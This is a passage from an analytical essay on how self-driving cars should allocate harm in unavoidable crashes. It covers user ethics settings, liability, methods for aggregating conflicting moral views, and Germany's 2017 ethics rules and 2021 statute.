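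The threshold is low because automation itself provides most of the safety and the harm-allocation rule adds little. For the same reason, buyers have little to fear from a mandate. An owner whose risk fell from 40 to 4 by switching cars would be far safer, even though the new car might sacrifice them. A government could try explaining this to the public before giving up on a mandate.

### Pedestrians have no setting

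The table of risks covers only owners. Someone who never rides in an automated car gains nothing when an owner selects self-protection, and may be more likely to die. Even if every owner were happy with selfish settings, so there were no prisoner's dilemma, pedestrians could still be worse off. The case for protecting pedestrians therefore does not depend on Gogoll and Müller being right.

Bracanović bases this objection on Immanuel Kant's principle that nobody may use another person merely as a means. People use one another all the time, but usually with consent. Someone who orders a pizza can safely presume that the delivery driver agrees to bring it, but not that the driver agrees to be run over so that the customer's car avoids crashing into the back of a truck.

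Bracanović raises the same objection to a mandate, because a passenger sacrificed under the law to save three pedestrians never agreed to that either. He also argues that a mandate would take away people's ability to make their own moral decisions when lives are at stake. He proposes giving cars no rule for choosing one life over another. But what a car does when its brakes fail still affects who is harmed. If it stays in its lane, it hits the people there, though the lack of a rule may spare them the insult of being ranked.

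Consent is also a reason to prefer a mandate to a user setting. Pedestrians can read a mandate, campaign against it and vote for the legislators who write it, but they have no vote on their neighbour's setting and will probably never know what it is. Bracanović replies that a majority can be morally wrong, which is true. A vote is also much weaker than individual consent, but it still gives pedestrians more say than a user setting does.

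Some passengers have no say in the setting either. A contributor to a discussion on Practical Ethics, an Oxford philosophy blog, imagined the tunnel case with a second child in the car, and it seemed unfair to them that this child should die just for being in the car instead of on the road. A parent who selected altruistic mode would be volunteering the child's life along with their own. Contissa and colleagues mention that users could change the setting when a child is on board, but the parent would have to remember to do so.

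### Settings that encode prejudice

Users who are free to choose any setting could choose one that no government should allow. Lin imagines owners choosing to save men over women, rich people over poor people, or Christians over Muslims. Even less hateful settings, such as saving insured drivers over uninsured ones, would make some people targets. Lin argues that victims could sue the manufacturer both for writing the algorithm and for letting the owner run it.

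This is a good reason to limit which settings users can choose, but not to deny them any choice. The ethical knob adjusts only how much the passengers' lives count compared with everyone else's, so users couldn't use it to favor one group of strangers over another. A ban on weighing personal characteristics, such as Germany's, could remain in force alongside it.

Owners could still use a permitted control in a prejudiced way. Contissa and colleagues see it as an advantage that owners can adjust the knob to the circumstances. But an owner could select egoistic mode before driving through a poor or immigrant neighbourhood and return to impartial mode afterwards. Residents there would then face more risk than people elsewhere, even though no personal characteristic would appear in the software. Fixing the setting for months at a time would make this harder, but it would also remove flexibility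 that parents might want.

Lin's other point is harder to answer. He thinks many people would find it offensive for owners to assume their own life matters more than other people's, and asks how different self-love is from hatred or indifference towards others. Most moral traditions do see a difference and let people give themselves some priority, but rarely unlimited priority. In a reader survey that Lin cites, 64 percent of respondents would rather have the car kill a child than kill them. If the survey is any guide, a regulator who permitted unlimited priority could expect many people to use it.

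### Passengers who do not own the car

Most of this argument is about an owner who buys a car, considers the options and rides in it for years. In a robotaxi, the owner is the operator, whose life is not at risk, so it matters a great deal whether the owner or the passenger chooses the setting. Millar refers to "owners (or passengers)" as if the difference hardly mattered. If the operator chose, Millar's objection to Google would apply in full, and the operator would have the same commercial reason as a manufacturer to favour its passengers.

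Passengers could choose the setting instead. Someone who orders a ten-minute ride at midnight is unlikely to study a moral question in an app, and may be a minor, drunk or in a hurry. Most people would accept the default, so the company that set it would in practice decide for them. Strangers sharing a ride might also want different settings, and the car could follow only one.

The argument that buyers will reject a mandate is weaker for robotaxis too. Bonnefon and colleagues asked about buying a car, a large purchase that a household keeps for years. Passengers on a single robotaxi trip accept its safety much as they accept a bus company's, without asking what the driver would do in a dilemma. Some might still avoid a service that could sacrifice them, and the back-seat effect in Frank and colleagues' study suggests the public may expect more protection for customers than for owners.

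If robotaxis replace many private cars, the choice between a user setting and a mandate could turn into one between a company's rule and a government's.

### Whether liability would deter selfish settings

A government might make owners pay for selfish settings instead of banning them. Under Contissa and colleagues' scheme, the defence of necessity could protect an owner from punishment, but the owner could still owe damages to the victim's family. Insurers would therefore charge higher premiums or offer less cover to owners who chose selfish settings.

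Insuring a selfish setting would probably cost owners very little. Suppose selfish settings caused two extra deaths outside the car per million vehicles each year, and courts awarded €5 million for each death. The insurer would need another €10 a year from each owner. That would compensate the victims' families, but it would hardly deter an owner who wanted the protection. The rarer the dilemmas, the less the extra premium would deter anyone. Insurance could do more about everyday risk, where selfish settings might cause frequent minor crashes that raised premiums noticeably.

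Criminal penalties could deter owners more. If Lin's view prevailed and prosecutors treated a selfish setting as premeditation, hardly anyone would knowingly choose it, and the law would in effect have banned it. If courts instead accepted the defence of necessity, the deterrent would largely disappear. Owners would not know which view applied until someone had died and a court had ruled. Bonnefon and colleagues left open whether a buyer who knowingly selects an algorithm is to blame for its results.

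Lin argues that manufacturers could be liable for offering a selfish option. If so, many would not offer it, which might settle the question before legislators do. Lin suggests that a law could limit this liability, as laws in some countries do for vaccine makers. Such a law would remove the manufacturers' main reason for caution, so it would need to specify which settings it covered.

### User choice within legal limits

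A legislature could limit how selfish a setting may be and leave the rest to users. Contissa and colleagues suggest something similar when they call for regulation or case law to set a threshold. On their continuous scale, the limit would be a number. For example, a law could let owners give the passenger's life any weight up to 0.6. Even at that limit, the car would have to accept a risk to its passenger of up to two-thirds of the risk it would otherwise impose on a pedestrian.

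If most owners wanted as much protection as possible, as Gogoll and Müller's argument suggests, they would probably set the control to 0.6, and the legal limit would become the rule for most cars. The legislature would still be making a moral choice, and would have to defend 0.6 against people who preferred 0.5 or 0.75. But the policy would let a minority of owners be more generous than the limit requires.

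Setting the limit at 0.5 is easier to defend. No owner could rank a stranger's life below their own, so the prisoner's dilemma among owners would not arise, and Steve could still choose to die for the child. The EU's ban on ranking people outside the car below its occupants appears to allow roughly this half of the scale. Millar's argument is also strongest for this half, since people have the clearest right to decide about their own lives. An altruistic setting should therefore apply only when every adult in the car has agreed to it and no children are on board.

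The limited setting would reassure few of the buyers Bonnefon and colleagues were worried about, because it would leave out the option those buyers most wanted. At 0.6 or 0.75, it might reassure more of them but increase the risk to pedestrians. Researchers could test this by randomly assigning people to be asked about a mandate, a limited choice or a free choice, and comparing how many in each group would buy the car.

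Even a narrow choice would complicate enforcement. Inspectors would have to check the car's behaviour across the permitted range before type approval, and the car would have to record its setting so that investigators could check it after a crash. A continuous setting also requires software that calculates risks explicitly, the kind Goodall prefers. If the system had learned from examples instead, designers might not be able to promise that moving the control from 0.6 to 0.5 would change the car's behaviour by the right amount.

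## Deriving one rule from conflicting moral views

A legislature imposes a rule on everyone whether it mandates one setting or lets owners choose within limits. Some citizens will think the rule is wrong, so it matters whether they can accept that the legislature chose it fairly. Researchers have proposed combining everyone's views mathematically, looking for reasons that people with different outlooks can accept, and testing popular views against ethical theories. A legislature could also compromise, or leave part of the decision to chance.

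These methods differ in how they treat people whose views are outvoted. Suppose a fifth of citizens still believe, after hearing the arguments, that a car should never swerve into anyone, however many people are in its path. Under simple majority rule, they would lose every time.

### A vote among models of voters

Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017), in *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, used 18.3 million Moral Machine answers from 1.3 million people to build software that could make ethical decisions for a car. There is no time to poll people before a crash, so the software relies on a statistical model of each voter. The researchers intended it only for cases where the car cannot avoid the harm and the law does not settle what to do.

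The software describes each possible outcome by 23 features, such as how many girls it affects and whether the people at risk are passengers. It uses a voter's past answers to estimate how much weight that voter gives each feature. It then scores each outcome by multiplying each feature by its weight and adding the results. The wider the gap between two scores, the more likely the voter is to choose the outcome with the higher one. A gap of 0 means even odds, a gap of 0.2 means a 58 percent chance, and a gap of 1 means 84 percent.

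Noothigattu and colleagues then averaged the weights of all 1.3 million voters. In a dilemma, the car would score each outcome using the average weights and choose the one with the highest score. They proved that if preferences follow this model, most common voting methods would produce the same winner, so nobody would need to argue about which method to use.

In 3,000 test dilemmas, the averaged model agreed with a fuller vote among the individual models 98.2 percent of the time with two possible outcomes and 95.1 percent with ten. These figures measure only what averaging loses, not whether the individual models resemble the people behind them. There is reason to doubt that they do, because the typical voter gave about 14 answers, too few to estimate 23 weights reliably. In a simulation with ten features, 30 answers per voter identified the right winner 84.3 percent of the time, and 100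 answers did so 92.4 percent.

Noothigattu and colleagues expect much of the error to cancel out across voters, which works for random mistakes but not for those that most voters share. Asking each voter more questions would help. In a related project with a Pittsburgh food charity, many participants answered up to 100 questions about which organisations should receive donations, and the resulting models predicted their choices about 90 percent of the time.

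Averaging can also let the never-swerve minority prevail where it would lose a simple majority vote. Suppose five people are in the car's path and one person is beside it. Four-fifths of voters slightly favour swerving, with a gap of 0.2, while the other fifth strongly favour staying in lane, with a gap of 1. The average is 0.8 × 0.2 − 0.2 × 1 = −0.04, so the car stays in its lane. If the majority's gap were 0.3 instead, the average would be +0.04 and the car would swerve. A small change in the strength of the majority's preference can therefore reverse the outcome in every such case.

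The model estimates how strongly people feel from how consistent their answers are, though the two are not quite the same. It gives large weights to people who always give the same answer and smaller weights to people whose answers look erratic because they judge each case on details that the 23 features leave out.

### When majorities go round in a circle

A legislature might prefer to hold an ordinary vote on a few simple rules instead of using voter models. Suppose it considers three: save the most people, spare the uninvolved (people outside the car who did nothing to create the danger), and stay in lane. Citizens fall into three equal groups.

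| What the group cares about most | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers | Save the most people | Spare the uninvolved | Stay in lane |
| Bystanders | Spare the uninvolved | Stay in lane | Save the most people |
| Predictability | Stay in lane | Save the most people | Spare the uninvolved |

Two-thirds of citizens prefer saving the most people to sparing the uninvolved, two-thirds prefer sparing the uninvolved to staying in lane, and two-thirds prefer staying in lane to saving the most people. Every rule therefore loses to another rule, even though each citizen's own ranking is consistent.

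The Marquis de Condorcet described this paradox in 1785. It lets whoever sets the order of the votes decide which rule wins. If the legislature votes on two of the rules and then puts the winner up against the third, the third always wins. A committee chair who wanted cars to stay in lane would only need to schedule that option last.

A better voting method cannot fully solve the problem. In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no method of turning individual rankings of three or more options into a consistent group ranking can guarantee all three conditions he thought it should meet. *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment* (Baum and Slavkovik, 2025) summarises the conditions: if everyone prefers one option to another, the group should too; the group's ranking of two options should depend only on how people rank those two; and no single person should always get their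 way.

Methods that award points for each position in a ranking break the condition about pairs. In an example from Noothigattu and colleagues, two groups of equal size rank five options, and each option gets four points for a first place, three for a second, and so on down to zero. The winner beats its closest rival by six points to five. If two of the other options are removed and the points are recounted, the rival wins by three points to two, although nobody has changed their mind. A car using this method might switch its choice from the left lane to the right because a parked truck had blocked a third manoeuvre that it would not have chosen anyway.

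The voter-model software avoids both problems because it gives each outcome a score that does not depend on the alternatives. But to do this, it has to assume that moral views are weighted sums of features. The never-swerve minority would object that no number of lives should outweigh their rule, and a weighted sum can express this only if the rule has infinite weight. If another group held the opposite view just as absolutely, the average would be meaningless.

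Everyday risk distribution is easier to put to a vote because it often means choosing a single quantity. Suppose three equal groups want cars to leave cyclists 1, 1.5 and 2 metres of space, and everyone prefers distances closer to their own. A majority then prefers 1.5 metres to any shorter distance, and a different majority prefers it to any longer one. The majority preferences don't form a circle, and people who wanted 2 metres get closer to their wish than they would if the 1-metre group had won.

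### Whose views, and how to measure them

Seth Baum (2020), in *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence*, raises a more basic objection to these schemes. A designer who wants software to follow society's views must first decide who counts as part of society (standing), how to find out what they think (measurement) and how to combine their views (aggregation). Baum argues that these decisions are themselves moral choices. Designers cannot leave them to the software, because it cannot start until they are made.

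The most obvious problem for vehicles is standing, or whose views count. If a car learned its driving style from its passengers, nobody else would have a say. Passengers might teach it to go fast, exposing other people to more pollution. Elections also exclude children under 15, who make up about a quarter of the world's population. They cannot drive, but they walk and cycle on the same streets as everyone else.

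Even for one person, the way moral views are measured can change the result. Baum imagines an environmentalist who drives fast. A car that copied her driving would speed, while one that followed her view of how people ought to drive would save fuel. Either method could be said to capture her real view. Likewise, officials who ask people about crash decisions will get different results if they offer an equal-treatment option than if they force a choice between victims.

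A regulator's reason for asking the public also matters. *Classes of Aggregation Rules for Ethical Decision Making in Automated Systems (2022)* looks for voting methods that come as close as possible to an approximately correct ethical principle. Baum points out that this assumes an independent standard of correctness, since it would be circular to say that the crowd is wise because the crowd thinks so. A regulator who thinks people deserve a say in decisions that affect them needs no such standard, but then cannot claim that the result is right.

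Defenders of aggregation can reply that somebody has to make these choices under any method, and that polling the public at least limits how far designers impose their own views. Baum accepts that it may. Baum and Slavkovik, who reach a similar conclusion about aggregation, want designers to state their assumptions and let people challenge and revise them. The never-swerve minority could then contest the questionnaire or the list of features, even with no hope of winning the vote.

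### Reasons that opponents can accept

Counting votes leaves out why people hold their views. Philosophers who favour public justification, an idea associated especially with John Rawls, think the reasons matter most. They hold that a government may impose a rule only if people with different moral and religious outlooks all have good reason to accept it.

Himmelreich (2018) argues in *Never Mind the Trolley* that trolley cases seem to demand a moral answer when the situation calls for a political one. Someone judging a trolley case wants the true answer, even if nobody else agrees, while a legislature needs a rule that people can live under together as they go on disagreeing. In a magazine article, Himmelreich adds that traffic concerns everyone in a city, so the city has to balance competing interests in a way that works for all of them. A legislator could therefore believe that saving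 the most lives is always right and still hesitate to force that view on people who reject it.

The test works well on some proposals. A manufacturer might say that its cars protect passengers first because passengers paid for them, but that gives pedestrians no reason to accept the rule. A regulator might say that cars should stay in their lane because other people can then predict where they will go. Drivers, pedestrians and cyclists all benefit from predictability, whatever they think about killing and letting die, though they could still disagree about whether predictability matters more than saving lives.

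As Savulescu and colleagues explain, most moral theories hold that people have equal standing, but philosophers interpret this differently. Utilitarians count everyone's happiness equally, followers of Immanuel Kant respect everyone's dignity equally, and strict egalitarians want everyone to face equal risk. All of them can accept a ban on weighing gender, ethnicity or religion, but they disagree about what else equal treatment requires.

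A utilitarian may think a child loses more by dying than an elderly person does, but could still accept a ban on autonomous systems weighing age. The reasons could be practical, such as that cameras misjudge people's ages or that older people might become afraid to go out without the ban. Public justification does not require people to accept a rule for the same reason.

Popular intuitions can fail the test too. In their 2025 book on regulating these dilemmas, Norbert Paulo and Lando Kirchmair imagine an empty self-driving car with failed brakes heading towards five pedestrians. The only way to save them is to steer a small automated car carrying one passenger into the empty car's path. Paulo and Kirchmair think this would be wrong, although they would allow a car to swerve away from a larger group and hit a smaller one. Many people share both intuitions, but Hölzer (2025) notes in an *Enter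 Technico* review of the book that no explanation of the difference has convinced many philosophers. A regulator who wrote this distinction into law would have trouble explaining to the families of the five why their relatives had to die.

Hölzer argues that cars should brake by default in crash scenarios instead of taking evasive action. People with very different moral views could accept this rule, since braking makes most impacts less severe and does not send the car towards anyone new. But the rule cannot help a car with no brakes, and a utilitarian would still object whenever swerving would clearly save more lives.

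Critics can fairly object that the public justification test demands too much. In the hardest cases, somebody could reasonably object to every complete rule, so the legislature would adopt none and manufacturers would decide. A defender can answer that people may accept a procedure as fair even when they object to its result. For example, citizens who oppose a speed limit usually accept that parliament may set one. The legislature could use public justification to exclude options supported only by bad reasons, then vote on the rest.

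On this account, the never-swerve minority is entitled to an explanation that does not assume its members are wrong about morality, but not to have its rule adopted. Members might reasonably find the explanation unsatisfying if they lose repeatedly. The approach also has to exclude some objections, such as those based on the belief that one ethnic group deserves more protection. Someone must decide which objections are reasonable, which again raises Baum's question of standing.

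### Testing public attitudes against ethical theories

Savulescu and colleagues propose a procedure called collective reflective equilibrium in practice, which uses both public opinion and moral philosophy. They adapted it from Rawls, who described how a person can adjust their principles and judgements about particular cases until the two fit together. In the collective version, officials and experts start from the public's judgements instead of their own. They look for a policy that fits widely held attitudes and that several moral theories support, without trying to discover which theory is true.

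The officials first check whether the survey sample represents the population, whether respondents understood the question and had time to think, and whether the order or wording of the questions changed the answers. They also look for signs that people would act differently from how they answer. Savulescu and colleagues cite experiments, some in virtual reality and some with real decisions about sacrificing animals, in which people were more willing to sacrifice a few to save many than surveys had suggested.

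The officials then compare the surviving attitudes with the main ethical theories. They drop any attitude that most reasonable theories reject, however popular. Where feasible, citizens' juries help clarify what the public means before the experts deliberate. The result goes into the ordinary democratic process as a policy proposal.

Savulescu and colleagues tried the procedure on several Moral Machine preferences, including the one for sparing the young. They thought this preference passed the screening, partly because it held across demographic groups and did not depend on whether visitors saw pictures or read text. People also act on age elsewhere, such as when doctors allocate organs for transplant. This evidence is less convincing than it looks because the Moral Machine did not give visitors the option to treat people equally.

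The table shows how the three theories that Savulescu and colleagues considered apply to three of these preferences. This simplified version of contractualism uses veil-of-ignorance reasoning.

| Preference | Utilitarians | Contractualists | Kantians, read strictly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Save the larger group | Accept | Accept | Reject |
| Spare the young | Accept | Probably accept when the age gap is large | Reject |
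| Spare women | Reject | Reject | Reject |

The contractualist view of age depends on how many years of life are at stake. Suppose a child can expect to live another 70 years and an elderly person another 10, and someone has an equal chance of being either. That person can expect 35 more years on average if the car always saves the child and 20 if it tosses a coin, a difference of 15 years. If the choice is instead between a 10-year-old with 70 years left and a 20-year-old with 60, always saving the younger one gives 35 years on average and a coin toss gives 32.5, a difference of only 2.5 years.

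Members of the public seem to reason similarly. In an earlier survey about intensive care for infants, participants generally chose the infant who would live much longer, but tended to prefer a coin toss when one would live 40 years and the other 41. Savulescu and colleagues therefore suggest that a car might save a 10-year-old over an 80-year-old but toss a coin between a 10-year-old and a 20-year-old. They leave the final policy to further research and deliberation.

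This suggestion would be awkward to turn into law. If the legislature set the threshold at a gap of 40 years, a car would choose at random between a 10-year-old and a 49-year-old but always save the child from a 51-year-old. The car would also have to judge their ages from a camera image in a fraction of a second. Given these problems and the doubts about the survey data, the case for programming cars to spare the young is weak. The case for saving the greater number is stronger, because the car needs less information and fewer people object.

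The procedure also leaves more to the experts' judgement than it first appears. Utilitarians and contractualists support both saving the larger group and, within limits, sparing the young, while strict Kantians reject both. Yet Savulescu and colleagues treat saving the larger group as nearly settled and sparing the young as an open question. They have good reasons for this, but those reasons don't come from counting theories. Officials might also reach a different result if they added a theory to the list or left one out. Savulescu and colleagues admit that they have no ready method for cases where some theories support a popular attitude and others reject it. They reply that a policy based on such an attitude can still be legitimate, though with weaker moral justification, and that elected politicians have the last word.

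This procedure gives minorities real protection from prejudice, but it has gaps. In the intensive care survey, participants always favoured infants without disabilities, even when the disability was mild. Savulescu and colleagues warn that this may be prejudice, since many disabled people report high satisfaction with their lives. But they do not rule out giving some weight to very severe disabilities, and disabled people might see that as the start of a ranking.

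The never-swerve minority would get a serious hearing because some respected philosophers share their view. But Savulescu and colleagues suggest that when theories conflict, officials could give more weight to those that better capture public opinion. The minority would then be outvoted, and officials would also discount the theory that supported them because too few people believed it.

### Lotteries

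A lottery would let the minority win sometimes. Officials could design one in several ways, and the design affects how many people die. Suppose again that a car will kill five people if it stays in lane and one person if it swerves. The table compares always saving the five with three kinds of draw. In the last one, the car picks a rule at random, with odds in proportion to each rule's public support, so it follows the never-swerve rule a fifth of the time.

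| Method | Chance that the five survive | Chance that the one survives | Average deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always save the five | 100% | 0% | 1.0 |
| Toss a coin | 50% | 50% | 3.0 |
| Weight the draw by group size | 83% | 17% | 1.7 |
| Weight the draw by public support | 80% | 20% | 1.8 |

The philosopher John Taurek defended the coin toss in 1977 because it gives each person an equal chance of getting what they need. But in the intensive care survey that Savulescu and colleagues cite, only two of 109 participants would toss a coin to choose between saving one life and saving five. Leaving the decision to chance was much more popular in the Australian survey of crash decisions.

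A lottery weighted by public support would treat voters fairly in a way that averaging does not, because each citizen would have the same chance of deciding a case. A fifth of the population would get its way about a fifth of the time. Noothigattu and colleagues already had software that picks a voter at random and draws an answer from that voter's model, but they used it only to test their system.

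The draw is fair to voters, but it kills 0.8 more people on average than always saving the five, and the extra victims might not have shared the view that led to their deaths. It's also hard to tell a grieving family that the car had an 80% chance of saving their relative. Supporters of lotteries can reply that a draw causes no extra deaths when the groups are the same size. It then gives everyone the same chance and avoids ranking the potential victims. The objection therefore rules out using lotteries for every dilemma, but not using them to break ties.

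Some practical problems are easier to deal with. Inspectors could not tell from one crash whether a car had followed the right odds, but they could run 10,000 simulated dilemmas and check that it stayed in lane about 2,000 times, give or take 80. The car could also record each draw for investigators. The legislature would have to exclude prejudiced rules before any draw, because otherwise a racist rule with 2 percent support would apply in about one case in fifty.

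### Compromise and vetoes

Legislators could instead write a single rule that gives each side part of what it wants. The rule might require a car to stay in its lane unless swerving would save at least three more people than it would kill. It would follow the never-swerve minority's view when swerving would save only a few more lives than it cost, and the majority's view when it would save many more. The average respondent in Habla and colleagues' Swedish survey had a threshold of this kind.

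The main weakness of a compromise is that it may match nobody's principles. People who think swerving into a bystander is killing will not think it becomes acceptable when it would save a third extra life. They might still accept the compromise, because it would result in fewer of the acts they oppose than losing outright. Politicians strike such bargains on other moral questions, and a bargain only requires each side to prefer it to the likely alternative.

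A minority could also get a stronger role in making the rule. Baum gives the example of the US Senate, where every state has two seats regardless of population, under a 1787 compromise that protected small states. Baum and Slavkovik suggest that in shared systems such as self-driving cars, there may be good reasons to let certain people, like a representative of an affected group, block decisions. For instance, a legislature could require any rule for allocating harm to win the support of both an ordinary majority and a body representing pedestrians and cyclists.

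This would protect people who bear risk from cars they do not own. It would do less for the never-swerve minority, whose members are probably scattered among drivers, cyclists and pedestrians and share only a moral belief. Giving every such group a veto would make deadlock likely, and the outcome would then depend on what happens without a rule. If manufacturers were free to decide, people who wanted passengers to come first could refuse to agree to anything else. The legislature could remove that advantage by naming a fallback in advance, such as braking and staying in lane. But any fallback favours someone, and this one would give the never-swerve minority a reason to block an agreement.

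## Germany's 2017 ethics rules and the binding law that followed

Germany was the first country to regulate dilemma situations by statute, according to Kirchmair. An expert commission published 20 ethical rules for automated driving in June 2017. Parliament made some of them binding in 2021, and the European Union adopted similar requirements in 2022. All three texts forbid cars from choosing between people by age or gender, but none clearly settles whether a car may kill one person to save five.

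### The commission and its task

Germany's transport minister appointed the Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving (2017) to develop ethical guidelines for the technology. It had 14 members and first met on 30 September 2016. The chair, Udo Di Fabio, was a law professor and former judge of the Federal Constitutional Court. The others included philosophers, engineers, legal scholars, a retired federal prosecutor and a Catholic auxiliary bishop. Daimler and Volkswagen each had an executive on the commission, and the heads of the German Automobile Club and the national consumer federation were also members. No member represented a pedestrian or cyclist organisation.

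The commission divided its work among five groups. Eric Hilgendorf, a professor of criminal law, led the group on unavoidable harm. Members also questioned outside experts and took test drives in experimental vehicles, but their account of the process includes no survey of citizens or public hearing. The rules therefore reflect what the commission's 14 well-informed members could agree on in about nine months.

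### Preventing dilemmas and ranking harms

Under rule 2, a government may license automated vehicles only if they are expected to cause less harm than human drivers, which the commission calls a positive balance of risks. If human drivers would kill 100 people over some distance and automated vehicles would kill 60, the balance is positive. Some of those 60 might have survived if humans had been driving, because software makes different mistakes, but the rule compares only the totals. So the commission accepted a policy that could leave some individuals worse off, even though the same rule puts the protection of individuals above all other utilitarian considerations.

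Rule 5 requires manufacturers to prevent dilemma situations. They can restrict vehicles to roads the software can manage, fit better sensors and brakes, or warn people in danger. Cities can help by installing road infrastructure that detects hazards. The rule also requires vehicles to drive defensively in ordinary traffic and pose as little risk as possible to vulnerable road users. Taken literally, minimizing risk would mean hardly driving at all, but the commission did not specify how much delay a passenger should accept to make a cyclist slightly safer.

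If prevention fails, rule 7 puts people before animals and property. A car must hit a dog or a parked van if that prevents an injury to a person. The commission knew that sparing one person could sometimes endanger many more, for example if the car hit a road tanker and caused an oil spill, or damaged the power grid and blacked out a city. To handle such cases, the software would have to predict the injuries that followed from the damage. The commission adopted the simple ranking anyway, because engineers could build it and it would reduce harm in most accidents. Where no person is at risk, the commission would put highly developed animals before ordinary property.

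In Rule 8, the commission held that choices between one human life and another depend on the specific situation, so nobody can standardise them or program them in a way that is beyond ethical question. It noted that under German criminal law, a driver who kills one person to save several acts unlawfully, but a court may decide that the driver is not to blame. The court reaches that decision after considering everything that happened, which a programmer cannot do when deciding in advance. The commission therefore wanted an independent public agency to study such accidents and collect the lessons.

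The commission also worried about who would make the decision. In its example, a car on a hillside road detects children playing ahead. A human driver could choose to go over the cliff to spare them. If software steered the car over the cliff, the driver would die because of someone else's decision, even if it was the right one. The commission thought this would undermine moral self-determination, and saw a danger of the state paternalistically prescribing the correct answer. Millar used a similar argument to defend user settings, but none of the commission's 20 rules proposes such settings.

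Rule 8 is a good reason for caution, but it leaves programmers without instructions for a car whose brakes have failed.

### The conflict inside rule 9

For unavoidable accidents, Rule 9 strictly prohibits distinguishing between people by age, gender, or physical or mental condition. It also prohibits offsetting victims against one another, which means accepting one person's death because it saves others. However, general programming to reduce the number of injuries "may be justifiable" under the rule. People who help create traffic risks must not sacrifice people who are not involved.

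The second and third of these statements seem to conflict, because software that reduces the number of injuries will sometimes steer a car into one person instead of five. In the discussion published with the rules, the commission tries to reconcile them by pointing out that nobody knows who will be hit when engineers write the software. If the program reduces the risk to every road user equally, it is in everyone's interest at that stage, including the people it later harms. The commission compares this to compulsory vaccination, which makes everyone safer on average but harms a few people whom nobody can identify beforehand.

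The condition that everyone must benefit equally is hard to meet. Suppose a million people usually travel alone and another million usually travel in groups. The table compares two rules using invented numbers.

| Rule in every car | Yearly deaths among lone travellers | Yearly deaths among group travellers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay in lane | 3 | 7 | 10 |
| Spare the larger group | 4 | 2 | 6 |

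A rule of sparing the larger group saves four lives a year, but lone travellers are more likely to die than before. The commission's argument would not justify this rule, because lone travellers could reasonably say it was never in their interest. The argument works well for general safety measures, such as shortening braking distances, but less well for the choice between one person and five.

The commission refused to conclude that a car may sacrifice one person to save several. It held that a death or serious injury caused by a vehicle is always a wrong, and that nobody has a duty to die for others. To address whether manufacturers would be liable for every such death, the commission compared the software to an airbag. A death caused by a faulty airbag is still a wrong, but the manufacturer is not liable if it did everything reasonably expected of it to prevent the death.

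Members disagreed most about cases where several people are already in immediate danger. Suppose a car without brakes is heading for six people spread across the road, and it can steer so that it misses either five of them or only one. The commission thought it would seem reasonable to choose the course that kills the fewest people. But it reported that it had neither reached full consensus nor concluded the discussion satisfactorily, and it recommended further study.

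This case differs from one in which the sixth person is standing safely on the pavement until the car swerves, but the boundary is hard to draw. Kirchmair applies the possible exception to Kohler's driver, who can steer away from a group of three and hit one or two people instead. If people off to the side count as already threatened, the exception covers most of the cases that the ban on offsetting was meant to govern.

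The commission's treatment of passengers is also difficult to apply. It held that the state may not oblige people to sacrifice their lives because they are using a car, so passengers' protection does not automatically come second. It also held that those involved in creating traffic risks must not sacrifice the uninvolved. These principles conflict if a car's brakes fail with a pedestrian ahead and a barrier beside the lane. The commission called protecting the uninvolved the fundamental principle, which suggests that the passenger should bear the harm. But a pedestrian crossing the road is taking part in traffic, and the commission did not define who counts as uninvolved.

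The commission's 14 members were experts, and after months of hearing one another's reasons they still disagreed about how the number of people harmed should count. This is fair evidence that such disagreement can survive discussion, but a group this small cannot show how common it is among the public.

### The judgment on hijacked aircraft

The constitutional background to the ban on offsetting victims is Article 1 of Germany's Basic Law, which makes human dignity inviolable. The Federal Constitutional Court applied it in February 2006 when it struck down a power in the Aviation Security Act that let the armed forces shoot down a hijacked passenger plane to save people on the ground. In the commission's summary of the judgment, the state may not sacrifice innocent people for the benefit of others, because doing so would reduce them to mere instruments. The commission noted that lawyers and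 philosophers dispute this position, but thought lawmakers should follow it.

The judgment does not easily apply to automated driving, because a minister who orders a plane shot down knows which people will die, while a legislature that regulates software does not. The commission relied on this difference when it argued that programming vehicles to minimise the number of victims might be compatible with Article 1.

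Kirchmair adds that shooting down a plane will almost certainly kill everyone on board, whereas a road collision may injure people only slightly or miss them. A car usually compares probabilities of harm instead of choosing certain deaths. Road users also share the risk. Someone who walks to work may ride home in a car, so the same rule may endanger them on one trip and protect them on the next. The passengers on a hijacked plane and the spectators in the stadium below did not share a risk in this way.

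Kirchmair finds some support in a case before the European Court of Human Rights. Russian forces had ended a hostage crisis in a Moscow theatre by using gas that affected both the hostages and the terrorists. The court held that using the gas did not violate the right to life under the European Convention on Human Rights, partly because the hostages had a real chance of surviving. As Kirchmair concedes, however, the gas was also meant to save the hostages. This makes the case different from that of a car swerving into a bystander, who gains nothing from the swerve.

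These differences matter most for general driving rules, such as how far to stay from cyclists, and less once a car has detected five people ahead and one on the pavement. The legislature did not know who that one person would be, but the software now has their exact position and is about to steer the car there. If the collision is very likely to be fatal, the case looks much more like that of the plane.

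Even Hilgendorf, who led the working group on unavoidable harm, has doubted whether the strict view can last. Kirchmair quotes him as suspecting that people can maintain that one life weighs as much as any number of lives only while choices between lives remain hypothetical textbook cases.

### What became German law

In 2021, parliament passed the Act on Autonomous Driving, which added section 1e to the Road Traffic Act. Section 1e sets technical conditions for vehicles that drive themselves in approved areas. Its wording appears in the bill that the federal government sent to parliament that March, *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Änderung des Straßenverkehrsgesetzes und des Pflichtversicherungsgesetzes* (Bundesregierung, 2021). Kirchmair reports that parliament passed the bill almost unchanged.

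Under section 1e, every vehicle needs an accident-avoidance system designed to avoid and reduce harm. When some harm is unavoidable, the system must take into account the importance of what is at stake and give human life the highest priority. If it cannot avoid endangering one human life or another, it may not give weight to personal characteristics. The section does not list these characteristics, but the government's reasons for the bill and the Library of Congress (2021) summary of the enacted law both give the same examples as rule 9.

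Parliament left out the rest of rule 9. Section 1e contains no ban on offsetting victims, no permission to reduce the number of injuries and no special protection for uninvolved people. The government explained that any rule on dilemmas had to respect human dignity and the right to life, and that a list of individual cases would always have gaps. It preferred a general framework for programmers.

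This explains why the Act contains no list of crash scenarios, but not why it contains no rule about the number of people endangered. A requirement to endanger as few people as possible, or to ignore numbers, would be just as general as the ban on weighing personal characteristics. Kirchmair suggests that the government may have left out such a rule because the commission had been unable to agree.

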